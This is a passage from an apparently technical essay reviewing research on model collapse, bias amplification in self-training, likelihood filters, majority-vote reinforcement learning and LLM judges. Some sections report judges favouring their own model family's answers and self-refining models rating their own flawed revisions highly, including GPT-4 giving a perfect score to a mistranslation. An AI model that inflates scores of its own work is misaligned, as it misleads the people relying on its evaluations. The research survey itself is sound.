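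Le tested this on abstracts of research papers written after OPT's pretraining, with 30% fresh text in each generation. Chains that restarted from the pretrained model each generation levelled off, while chains that kept their changed parameters continued to get worse at predicting rare words. Compared with a chain trained only on fresh text, the extra penalty per rare word was 0.83 for the chains that kept their parameters and 0.48 for those that restarted.

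In a separate experiment on facts, carrying the parameters forward helped. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, so the pretrained model could not know the answers. With 30% fresh text, the chains that restarted each time gave the right city for 19% of people, compared with 55% for chains trained only on fresh text. The chains that carried their parameters forward reached 65%, because each generation added to what the last had learned. All of the fresh text was true, so the experiment shows how a model can lose or build up knowledge, but not whether true or false statements become more common when the fresh text contains both.

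### How much fresh text is enough

People often state the amount of human text needed to prevent collapse as a percentage. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, argues from the Wright–Fisher model that the absolute number of real samples matters more. If a chain receives $m$ real samples in each generation, and these are a small part of the total, its variety settles at about

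$$\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

of the variety in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds, and ten preserve 95%, regardless of how much generated text there is.

The measure of variety here is the chance that two random items differ, which depends mostly on the common items. Preserving rare items takes far more real samples. An item with frequency $p$ appears in a batch of $m$ real samples with probability of about $1-e^{-mp}$, so even 10,000 real samples per generation have only a 63% chance of including an item that makes up one in 10,000. Ten real samples could preserve a question's three main answers, but they would almost certainly miss a correct answer that only one source in 10,000 gives.

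Fresh data also restore whatever people write, true or not. If human text supports A, B and C in the proportions 50, 30 and 20, fresh samples pull the model back toward those proportions. This protects all three equally from disappearing by chance. To move the model toward B, the new text would have to contain something the old text didn't, such as the result of an experiment.

Gilestro also measured how far trained neural networks depart from pure drift. Two networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs. Without real data, it went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations, but it kept all thirty when about 10% of the data was real. Gilestro therefore describes a real learner's behavior as drift plus a measurable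 bias that can slow or speed the loss of variety.

### The first experiments, and correct answers without variety

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 and published the best-known version of their study in 2024. They described an early stage, in which a model loses the rare parts of the original data, and a late stage, in which it loses nearly all variety. Seddik and colleagues point out that their own result leads to the same sequence, since unlikely words tend to disappear first and eventually only one remains. Shumailov and colleagues also identified a source of error besides limited samples, which is that a model may be unable to represent the data accurately however much of it there is. Much of the public alarm came from the experiment that retrained models without any human text, but even in this first study, keeping 10% of the original data left only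 a minor loss of quality.

These early studies mostly measured how well models predicted human text, which does not separate correctness from variety. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, measured both. They trained a small model from scratch on 10,000 logical expressions that evaluate to True, such as "not (True and False)". They counted a generated expression as correct if it was valid and evaluated to True, both of which a computer can check.

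The share of correct expressions dropped by around 20% in the first generation, then rose to 100% by the sixth. Meanwhile, the model wrote fewer and fewer different expressions: thousands in the tenth generation, about 400 in the fifteenth, fewer than ten in the twenty-first, and only one in the thirty-ninth. The model was then useless because it could only repeat that expression, although it was perfectly accurate by the usual standards.

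Briesch and colleagues ran a control which showed that the loop makes a model more consistent with whatever was common at the start, whether or not it is true. When they started with expressions that all evaluate to False, the same thing happened in reverse, and the model ended up writing only False expressions. Of five runs that started with an even mixture, two moved toward True over ten generations (one quickly, one slowly), one moved quickly toward False, and two stayed balanced.

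Briesch and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which gives the most probable words an extra advantage in every round, so their result may not show that retraining itself favours the popular. Even this mild setting makes a large difference over time. If the three answers in the example are single words, and we ignore drift, each round raises every answer's share to the power of 1.25, then rescales the shares to total 100%. A has 54% and B has 29% after one round, A has 79% and B has 17% after five, and A has 99% after ten.

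At temperature 1, B would have stayed at 30% on average. The lower temperature probably explains much of the steady rise in correct expressions, although the study did not test temperature 1. Developers often generate text at temperatures below 1 because the results look better, so a loop that seems unfiltered may still systematically favour common answers.

Fresh data slows the loss of variety and can probably stop it before none is left. In Briesch and colleagues' experiments with a growing dataset, variety fell by about 36% over 50 generations with little or no fresh data and by about 11% when a quarter of the added data was fresh. They concluded that fresh data could only slow the loss, and expected variety to reach zero eventually. That was probably too pessimistic, because variety levelled off in Le's chains with fresh text, as the theory of drift predicts.

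### When the learner has preferences of its own

Unlike drift, a learner's bias has a direction. The previous section described one such bias, a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors, which doesn't come from the frequencies in the training text. When a model is repeatedly trained on its own output, even a slight bias can act again in every round.

Researchers on the evolution of human language studied this problem before there were large language models. In what they call iterated learning, one person learns a language from examples, produces new examples for the next person, and so on. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed the case where every learner follows Bayes' rule. A learner sees data $d$ and gives each possible language, or hypothesis $h$, the probability

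$$P(h\mid d) = \frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

The prior, $P(h)$, is the probability that the learner gives $h$ before seeing the data. The lower it is, the more evidence the learner needs before adopting $h$. Griffiths and Kalish include in the prior everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, such as knowledge from other subjects and limits on memory.

They first assume that each learner picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities. In that case, after enough learners, the probability of each hypothesis is simply its prior probability, whatever the first learner saw. To see why, suppose that hypotheses already occur with their prior probabilities in one generation. Then data occur with probability $P(d)$, and the next learner adopts $h$ with probability

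$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

So the prior reproduces itself. Any other distribution moves toward it, because the original data enter the chain only once while the prior influences every step. The theorem requires that a chain can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other. Riis's word-counting model violates this condition because a word that has disappeared can never return, so the model gets stuck on whichever words happened to survive.

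A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose there are two languages, the prior gives the first a probability of 60%, and each learner hears a single utterance, which fits the speaker's language 95% of the time and the other language 5% of the time. If the first speaker uses the second language, the chance that a later learner uses the first is 12% after one step, 40% after five, 53% after ten and 59% after twenty. The first speaker's language soon has little effect, even though each learner usually acquires the language of the speaker they hear.

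In the example with three answers, suppose the learner's prior gives C 60% and the other two 20% each. In the long run, the chain would give C 60% of the time, even though C is false and began as the least common answer. An answer can therefore spread in such a loop without being true or popular in the data. If the prior favoured B, the true answer, the same process would spread B instead.

### Sampling a hypothesis or choosing the best one

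The result changes if each learner always adopts the most probable hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish show that the outcome then depends on the amount and accuracy of the data as well as on the prior. In the example with two languages, an utterance that is 95% reliable outweighs a 60% prior, so the learner adopts whichever language the utterance fits. Mistakes are equally likely in both directions, so in the long run each language occurs half the time and the prior has no effect. If the utterances are only 55% reliable, the 60% prior outweighs them, and every learner adopts the language the prior favors.

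Ren, Guo and colleagues extended this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They assume that a model reading examples in its prompt behaves approximately like a Bayesian learner that chooses the best hypothesis. They argue that a long chain of such models puts all its probability on one peak of the prior, meaning a hypothesis with higher prior probability than similar ones. The example with reliable utterances shows that this can't be true of every chain, but it is a reasonable prediction when the evidence is weak.

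Ren and colleagues first used a puzzle about which of five objects switch on a light. A model saw a few examples, wrote down a rule and used it to produce examples for the next round. To create a bias, they renamed one object "screen" and added an irrelevant sentence to the instructions, "Turn off the screen after the experiment." This made the model more inclined to put "off" next to "screen" in its rule, although the correct entry was "undetermined". When the examples gave only weak evidence about the rule, the probability of the wrong entry rose to nearly 100% for five of the six bias strengths they tried.

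In a related test, the models started with eight examples and from then on passed on only examples they had generated. The final rules explained an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the original eight, depending on the model. Imitation alone had lost information that the first model had been given. When a program also checked each rule against the original examples, the averages rose to between 6.5 and 7.7.

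A second experiment had models invent acronyms. Language models tend to prefer common words, so Ren and colleagues started chains in which few of the acronyms were common words and watched whether that share grew. It grew from 4 out of 20 to about 93% in one case, and from 2 out of 20 to 44% in another. Common words were a minority in the starting examples but are frequent in the language as a whole. The loop therefore did favor what was popular, but popular in the model's pretraining text rather than in the current round's data.

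These tests changed only the prompts, not the models' parameters. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) did the same, using such chains to find out what GPT-4 assumes. In one task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted how often the coin would land heads in future. A program then used this prediction to generate the next ten flips. Over twelve rounds, most chains moved close to 0% or 100% heads. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as GPT-4's prior about coins. But a model with no prior that repeated the observed frequency would also drift toward 0% or 100%, and would do so quickly because each sample has only ten flips.

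Their other tasks are better evidence. In one, GPT-4 predicted how long a man of a given age would live, and the program chose the next man's age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan. The chains quickly settled on a distribution similar to the one people produce in the same task, which drift would not explain.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the theory by training LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own output for ten generations, starting each generation from the same pretrained model. The models lost rare forms first, and word endings became more regular in English, German and Turkish. A measure of how consistently similar meanings had similar sentence structures rose to 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Guo and colleagues argue that drift alone would not produce this rise and fall, whereas a preference for simple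 patterns would first make the language more regular and then impoverish it.

The loss of rare forms is weaker evidence for their theory than it seems. By default, they sampled at temperature 0.8 with nucleus sampling, which in their version excludes the least probable words that make up the last 5% of probability. Both settings remove rare words directly, so the sampling procedure itself caused some of the loss.

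The theorem also assumes that all learners have the same prior. But the web text that the next model trains on is written by people and by models from many companies. *Iterated Learning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists the effect of such mixed biases as an open question.

### Whether models amplify their own traits

If self-training reliably strengthened a model's inclinations, small flaws in its character would be dangerous. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested for this effect with seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity and pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA. They gave a model a trait by training it on a few examples, had it generate text, trained a new copy of the original model on that text, and repeated the process. Another language model scored the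 strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

When the models wrote free-form documents, this happened in only 12 of 270 trials, which covered three of the traits and four models. When they wrote chat answers, it was also rare and depended on tiny details. One model became much more superstitious after starting from 24 examples. With 26 examples, the trait had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. With larger amounts of data, traits stayed about as strong as they were, in one case for at least 20 cycles. ("Idempotent" in the title means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.)

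Much of this is what one would expect from drift. In the clearest cases of amplification, each cycle used only 30 or 40 generated examples, so chance could strongly affect the results, and the amplification disappeared with larger samples. The amplified models also tended to become incoherent, and the one with the most superstitious output ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

The results are consistent with Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, because a planted trait is in the first round's data, not in the learner's prior. Each new model starts from the same original, which lacks the trait, so by the theorem the trait should eventually fade. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, studied leanings that every model in the chain shared from the start. Together, the two studies suggest that the leanings to worry about are those from the common base model, because they return in every generation.

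Roe and colleagues did find reliable amplification with a different training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In their loop, the preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. Each round therefore reinforced whatever distinguished the latest model from the original, and the parameters carried over to the next round. Traits grew in many of these runs and reached an extreme in some. When Roe and colleagues restarted each cycle from the original model, amplification mostly disappeared. It remained in one setting, with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, but stopped after the second cycle.

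The rule that newer answers are better gives this loop a direction that plain imitation, with sampling at temperature 1, does not have. The loop is a simplified picture of a company that keeps updating a chatbot because users prefer its latest version. It suggests that returning to a fixed base model is a useful precaution.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a more worrying conclusion in an earlier study, *Bias Amplification*. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own continuations of political text, and it leaned further to the right with each generation. They tried three remedies, including keeping some of the original data and accumulating data from all rounds. The political shift continued even when these remedies reduced model collapse (here, the loss of general quality).

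In *How Machine Learning Models Amplify Bias During Training*, an online version of the same research, Wang, Wu and colleagues also used a simulation to find out what the effect requires. Ordinary training that started from the true distribution did not amplify bias over ten generations. The bias grew only when the simulation included a biased pretrained model and gave extra weight to what that model already favoured. This agrees with the theory of iterated learning, in which the bias has to come from the learner.

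The study covers one old model and one political dimension, while Roe and colleagues tested more traits on newer models, so I would not expect steady political drift in every model that trains on its own text. Its result about remedies is still important, because old or fresh human text replaces the words and answers that a chain loses by chance but may do much less about a leaning that each new model introduces.

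## Keeping only the most likely text

Training a model to imitate its own output does not, by itself, change each answer's expected share. But developers rarely train on a representative sample of that output. They often generate text at a low temperature, or generate more than they need and keep the text to which some model assigns the highest probability. Both practices favor common forms in every round of training.

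### Low temperature, repeated

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results to total 1. Let $p_0(w)$ be the original probability of word $w$, and suppose that each new model learns the sampled frequencies exactly. After one round, the probabilities are proportional to $p_0(w)^{1/T}$. The second round raises these to the power $1/T$ again, which gives $p_0(w)^{1/T^2}$, and the first round's rescaling cancels out because it was the same for every word. After $k$ rounds,

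$$p_k(w) = \frac{p_0(w)^{(1/T)^k}}{\sum_{w'} p_0(w')^{(1/T)^k}}$$

The earlier figures for the running example at $T=0.8$ follow from this formula. After five rounds the exponent is $1.25^5$, or about 3.05, which turns the starting shares of 50%, 30% and 20% into about 79%, 17% and 5%. The process accelerates because the exponent grows each round. A is 1.7 times as common as B at the start, 4.8 times after five rounds and 116 times after ten. B would have taken over instead if it had started with 50%.

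Fresh human answers limit the damage. If they make up 30% of each round's data and keep the original proportions, A levels off at about 66% and B at 22%.

The formula is exact only for single-word answers. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that lowering the temperature word by word generally differs from raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power. Suppose a model starts 60% of its answers with "Charles", followed equally often by "Darwin" or "Lyell", and the other 40% with "Alfred", always followed by "Wallace". "Alfred Wallace" is the most common full answer, but after five rounds at $T=0.8$ it falls from 40% to 22%, because "Charles" is the more common first word. If each round instead raised the probabilities of the full answers to the power 1.25, "Alfred Wallace" would rise to 55%. The results differ because sharpening whole texts favours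 first words with few likely continuations, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows, while lowering the temperature word by word doesn't take later words into account. A low temperature therefore makes common next words more common, even when they don't lead to the most common answer.

### How much of this happens in a real model

Sharpening is not built into self-training, as Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, show with a short calculation. Training on an output $y$ moves the parameters in the direction $\nabla \log p(y)$. If the outputs come from the model's own unaltered distribution, the average movement is

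$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = 0$$

because the probabilities always total 1. Individual samples still push the model around at random, but the pushes have no overall direction.

They then looked for the causes of sharpening in an ordinary loop. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered 3,000 trivia questions at temperature 1 and then trained twice on each answer. Nucleus sampling again cut off the last 5% of probability for each token. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell by 60% between the first and fifth sets of answers.

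Training on each answer only once prevented most of this loss, and sampling without the cutoff prevented some of it. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, though this result comes from a single run. The cutoff's effect is self-reinforcing. Once a word's probability reaches 95%, the sampler always picks it, which happened at 73% of steps in the original model and 90% after five rounds.

Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident. The model's confidence had increased without a gain in accuracy, which is a problem for anyone who uses that confidence to decide which text to keep.

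### Likelihood filters

A likelihood filter can act much faster than temperature. If a developer samples many answers to the example question and keeps the most probable half, the filter keeps every A and discards every B and C, so the true answer disappears in one round.

The same difference in strength appears in numerical data. Sampling from a bell curve at $T=0.8$ reduces the variance by 20%, while keeping only the half of the samples closest to the peak reduces it by 86%. Keeping the data from all earlier rounds protects a model against drift, but Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that variety can still collapse under this kind of selection.

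Le compared several filters in the chains of trigram models described earlier. Each generation produced twice as much text as it needed and kept half. These are the results for Darwin's book after twelve generations:

| Text kept | Rare-word coverage | Perplexity, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.20 | 7.7 times |
| Most probable under the model itself | 0.24 | 7.9 times |
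| Most probable under a model of separate human text | 0.02 | 11.2 times |
| Closest match to human word sequences | 0.03 | 107.5 times |
| Text with more rare words | 0.56 | 12.3 times |

Keeping the half of the text that OPT-125m scored as most likely removed nearly all the rare words, even though OPT-125m was trained on human writing. After ten generations, rare-word coverage was 0.05, compared with 0.57 when a random half was kept. Filtering with OPT-125m also made the chain worse at predicting human text. Selecting by the trigram model's own likelihood had done no worse than selecting at random, but OPT-125m's scores separate whole passages more sharply.

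Le compares these filters to conformist copying, an idea from the study of culture. Someone who copies a randomly chosen person adopts a custom with a probability equal to its frequency. A conformist adopts common customs more often than that and rare ones less often. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1985 that learning by conformity takes little effort but gradually reduces variety. Sampling at a temperature below 1 fits this definition well. Conformity and likelihood filters are both sensible when most people are right.

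Developers who clean web text for pretraining also use such scores to keep pages that resemble a reference collection. Le predicts that these filters will speed up the loss of rare knowledge in large models too, but tested nothing larger than OPT-125m. Developers also usually filter a mixture of human and generated text, rather than repeatedly filtering one model's output, so Le's figures probably overstate the effect of a single pass.

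Sumit and colleagues note that Fu and colleagues proved in 2025 that filtering by a model's confidence prevents collapse when a fixed base model scores several candidates for each prompt. When Sumit and colleagues instead had each model keep the more confident half of its answers, average confidence ended up 4.6 percentage points too high, compared with 0.3 points too low when the models kept a random half. They ran the confidence filter only once, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a filter can prevent one kind of failure while making another worse.

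### Judges that like familiar text

Developers increasingly use one language model to judge another's output, and these judgments can determine what goes into the next training set. If the judge favors text to which it assigns high probability, it acts partly as a likelihood filter.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour answers from their own family. Models from four open families compared answers from all four, and no model judged its own output. The study compared how each family's answers did with a judge from the same family and with the other three judges, to avoid mistaking a strong family for a favoured one. Every family did better with its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, with each token about twice as probable on average. Adjusting for this reduced the family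 effect by 61%. That is consistent with judges preferring familiar text, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity caused the preference.

Other measurements suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which tested judges on answers in different languages, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and perplexity. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own programming answers even among answers they found very easy to predict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that changing only the label that named the author shifted judges' scores.

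Post-training could conceivably make the problem worse by teaching a model both to write predictably and to reward predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with short stories from two model families at successive stages of training. Post-training made the stories more predictable. Their surprisal per token, measured with a model from the other family, fell by 7% to 9% for one family and about 24% for the other. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

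Even a five-point preference for familiar answers could matter when training is repeated. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often. In each round, a developer draws pairs of its answers at random, has a judge choose one from each pair, and trains the next model on the winners. If the judge chooses the more familiar answer 55% of the time when the two differ, that answer's share rises from 50% to 73% in ten rounds. A judge's skill at spotting errors could easily outweigh such a small preference, but when the judge can't tell which answer is right, the preference may determine which one becomes more common.

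### Human raters

People have a similar preference, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They tested for it on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had been rated equally correct. Raters tended to score a response as more helpful if it had a higher likelihood under a pretrained model. Correctness doesn't explain this preference, but some of it may be reasonable, since a conventional answer can be clearer.

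To see what this does in training, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as $r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the standard reinforcement learning objective, with its penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model, gives the best policy as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

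When several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. With $\alpha/\beta = 0.25$, this is the same as sharpening the distribution over whole answers with a temperature of 0.8. This may be why a chatbot in one of the paper's examples told the same joke about coffee five times in a row.

A rare correct answer can still become the most common one if it is useful enough, but typicality bias makes this harder. In the running example, B becomes more common than A if its advantage in $r_{\text{true}}$ is greater than $0.51\beta$ without typicality bias, or $0.64\beta$ with $\alpha/\beta=0.25$. The estimates of $\alpha$, 0.57 and 0.65, come from average likelihoods per token, so they can't be used directly in this formula to predict how much a particular chatbot sharpened.

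The narrowing is also partly reversible. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two thirds of the original model's variety by asking models for several responses together with their probabilities. A model asked directly to name a US state kept giving a few, such as California and Texas, but its answers came close to the frequencies in a pretraining corpus when they asked for a distribution. Post-training seems to have made the less typical responses harder to get without erasing them.

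### Models that revise their own work

In self-refinement, a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own draft. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but the final draft may become training data. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the models of the time increasingly overrated their own revisions. Each model revised translations from four languages into English, scored each revision from −25 to 0 and accepted it only if the score had improved. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the model's score minus an outside score. On a sample of Yoruba translations that a graduate student rated, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points over ten rounds, while the student's ratings showed no measurable improvement.

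One sentence should have said that some mice were no longer diabetic. GPT-4's second revision read "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 gave this revision a perfect score, but the human rater gave it −11.

This pattern can appear even if the model has no bias toward its own style. If its scores contain random errors, accepting a revision only when the score rises favors revisions whose scores are too high by chance. The gap between the scores and the truth then tends to grow, even if the scores were right on average at the start.

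Newer results are better but mixed. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each. At temperature 0, it stopped changing them after an average of 2.6 rounds. A Gemini model compared versions of ten abstracts, chose the final version every time and found no change of meaning. Without human raters, we can't tell how much of the apparent improvement reflects a preference the two models share.

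Self-bias may also be weaker when the task is concrete. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) gave models program-confirmed corrections to their own drafts, such as adding a required word. The models rejected 15.3% of these corrections, while other models rejected 20.4% of the same ones. The difference could be due to chance, and the study could have missed a modest bias.

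Finding the errors seems to be the harder part. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), repeated self-revision added almost no information after the first pass. By contrast, *RefineBench* (2025) reports a gain of 44.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the prompt included a checklist of what a good answer needed. Self-revision doesn't always narrow a model's answers. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), models kept recovering correct answers over several rounds, and their answers remained varied.

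### The case for removing garbled text

One argument for likelihood filters is that improbable text is often bad, and Le's results partly support this. The filter that favoured rare words kept far more of them, but it also kept the errors around them, so perplexity rose more than it did when keeping a random half of the text.

In Le's experiments, though, a chain that kept the most likely half of its text predicted human text worse than one that kept a random half. It should have done better if the likelihood filter's main effect were removing errors. Perplexity rose by a factor of 11.2 with the reference filter and 7.7 with random selection. A small character-level model needed 5.18 bits per character of human text after likelihood filtering and 3.93 after random selection. Both methods discard the same amount of text, so the difference comes from what they discard.

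How useful such cleaning is depends on how much garble the model produces. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained two small models repeatedly on their own continuations of Wikipedia articles. The table gives their perplexity before and after nine rounds of retraining:

| Model | Perplexity at the start | After sampling at temperature 1 | After sampling at temperature 0.9 |
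|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 29 | 59 | 45 |
| SmolLM2 (2025) | 13 | 15 | 24 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.9 left GPT-2 better at predicting human text than plain sampling would have, because plain sampling had led to text quite unlike human writing. The same change did considerably more harm than good to the newer SmolLM2. A measure of variety within each text fell by about 70% in both models, and GPT-2 became much more repetitive.

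*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) examined how samplers that cut off improbable words affect accuracy. The cutoff improved accuracy at a temperature of 1.3 on models that break down at high temperatures, but brought no improvement at 0.7 or 1.0 on robust models. These tests involved no retraining, but they suggest that a stronger model has less garble to remove and so gains less from a filter that also discards rare text.

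## Rewarding the majority answer

Unlike a likelihood filter, which scores how a text is worded, majority-vote reward compares only final answers, so two solutions that reach 42 by different routes count as agreeing. Training on this agreement can work because agreement is often good evidence that an answer is correct.

### When agreement is evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet calculated how often the majority of a jury is right if the jurors judge independently and each is right with probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with three jurors, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. If $p$ is 0.4, the majority of 101 jurors is right only 2% of the time. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be right if $p$ is above 0.5 and less likely if $p$ is below 0.5.

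Condorcet's jurors chose between two verdicts, but a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so the correct one can win with far fewer than half of the votes. In the earlier example, where the correct answer has a 30% chance and ten unrelated slips have 7% each, a vote among 64 samples picks the correct answer about 99% of the time. If a single mistake has the whole 70%, the vote almost never picks the correct answer. Voting therefore corrects errors that produce many different answers, such as slips in arithmetic, but not a misconception that leads to the same wrong answer every time.

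Samples from one model are drawn independently but from the same probabilities, so a larger vote only identifies the model's most probable answer more reliably. Whether that answer is right depends on the model and the question.

### How the training works

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, repeats these steps:

1. The model answers a question many times.
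2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and finds the most common one.
3. Solutions that reached this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as GRPO makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less probable.
5. The updated model answers again, and a new vote decides the next rewards.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, independently proposed the same reward under the name Self-Rewarded Training. They mostly train on large problem sets and test the model on different problems. Each update uses 16 problems with 32 solutions each. Solutions without a readable final answer don't vote, and the program skips a problem if none of its solutions has one. The method takes no more compute than ordinary reinforcement learning with gold labels, which also needs many samples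 per problem.

In the running example, suppose ten samples contain five As, three Bs and two Cs. The rewards have an average and a standard deviation of 0.5, so under GRPO each A scores +1 and each B or C scores −1. The method penalises the solutions that reached B, the true answer, as much as those that reached C. Once all samples agree, every reward equals the average and training on the question no longer changes the model.

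### Why the leading answer takes over

He and colleagues show where this process leads by starting from the standard reinforcement learning objective, in which $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the rewards held fixed, we can rewrite it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

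and $Z$ makes the probabilities total 1. The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy $\pi$, and the remaining divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

The majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0. The best policy therefore multiplies the probability of every solution that reaches the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone, and rescales. If the majority answer has a share $p$ before the update, its new share $p'$ satisfies

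$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each idealised update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, whether or not the answer is true. With $\beta=1$ the factor is about 2.72, and the example develops like this:

| Updates | A | B (true) | C | Chance that ten samples include B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 97% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 11% | 83% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 5% | 52% |
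| 3 | 95% | 3% | 2% | 25% |

B remains 1.5 times as common as C because each update multiplies the shares of all losing answers by the same factor. After ten updates, B's share is about 0.003%.

In practice $\beta$ is much smaller. Shafayat and colleagues use 0.001, so a full idealised update would multiply the odds by $e^{1000}$ and take A to almost 100% at once. Real training moves only a small part of the way in each step, so A takes over gradually. If every step covered a tenth of the remaining distance to 100%, A would reach 55% after one step and pass 95% after 22.

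The derivation also measures the penalty from the current model at every update, whereas many training programs measure it from the original model throughout. With $\beta=1$, measuring from the original model would stop A at 73% however long training continued. With $\beta=0.001$, the stopping point is so close to 100% that the penalty offers almost no protection.

He et al. prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if the same answer wins every vote and every update makes real progress. They checked both assumptions on four mathematics problems, using 1,024 samples per vote. The winner never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8% in 50 steps. In one case, the model had at first given the winning answer only about once in 15 tries, but this was more often than it gave any other answer, and the share rose to 99%.

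Votes in ordinary training use far fewer samples, so the first assumption can fail. With eight samples, A wins only about 68% of votes in the example, while B wins 23% and C wins 9%. If each update were as large as in the table, a single chance win for B would raise it from 30% to 54% and cut A to 33%, and B would then probably win the following votes too. With smaller updates, the effects of many votes average out, so A nearly always wins in the end. Chance matters more when the two leading answers start almost level.

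### How often the majority is right

When the most common answer is correct, convergence on it is what a developer wants. After training, a model that used to need a vote to get a question right does so on a single try. Liao and colleagues found roughly this for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and AMC and AIME are American school competitions, of which AIME is the harder.

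| Test | One answer, before training | Majority of 16 answers, before training | One answer, after TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 73.0% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The majority answer was wrong on 35% of the questions in MATH-500, 51% in AMC and 81% in AIME. On the two harder tests, the trained model's single answers were about as accurate as the untrained model's majority vote or slightly less accurate, as one would expect if training mainly made the model more likely to give each question's majority answer. On MATH-500, the trained model did better than the vote, which suggests that training on some questions also helped it answer others.

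MATH-500 problems have five levels of difficulty. Before training, the model's accuracy was between 22% and 36% at every level, with 26% at the easiest and 22% at the hardest. After TTRL, accuracy was 95% at the easiest level, 70% at the fourth and 47% at the hardest. The model's failures on easy problems were probably scattered or poorly formatted answers, which a majority vote can filter out, while its failures on the hardest problems more often produced a wrong answer that could win the vote.

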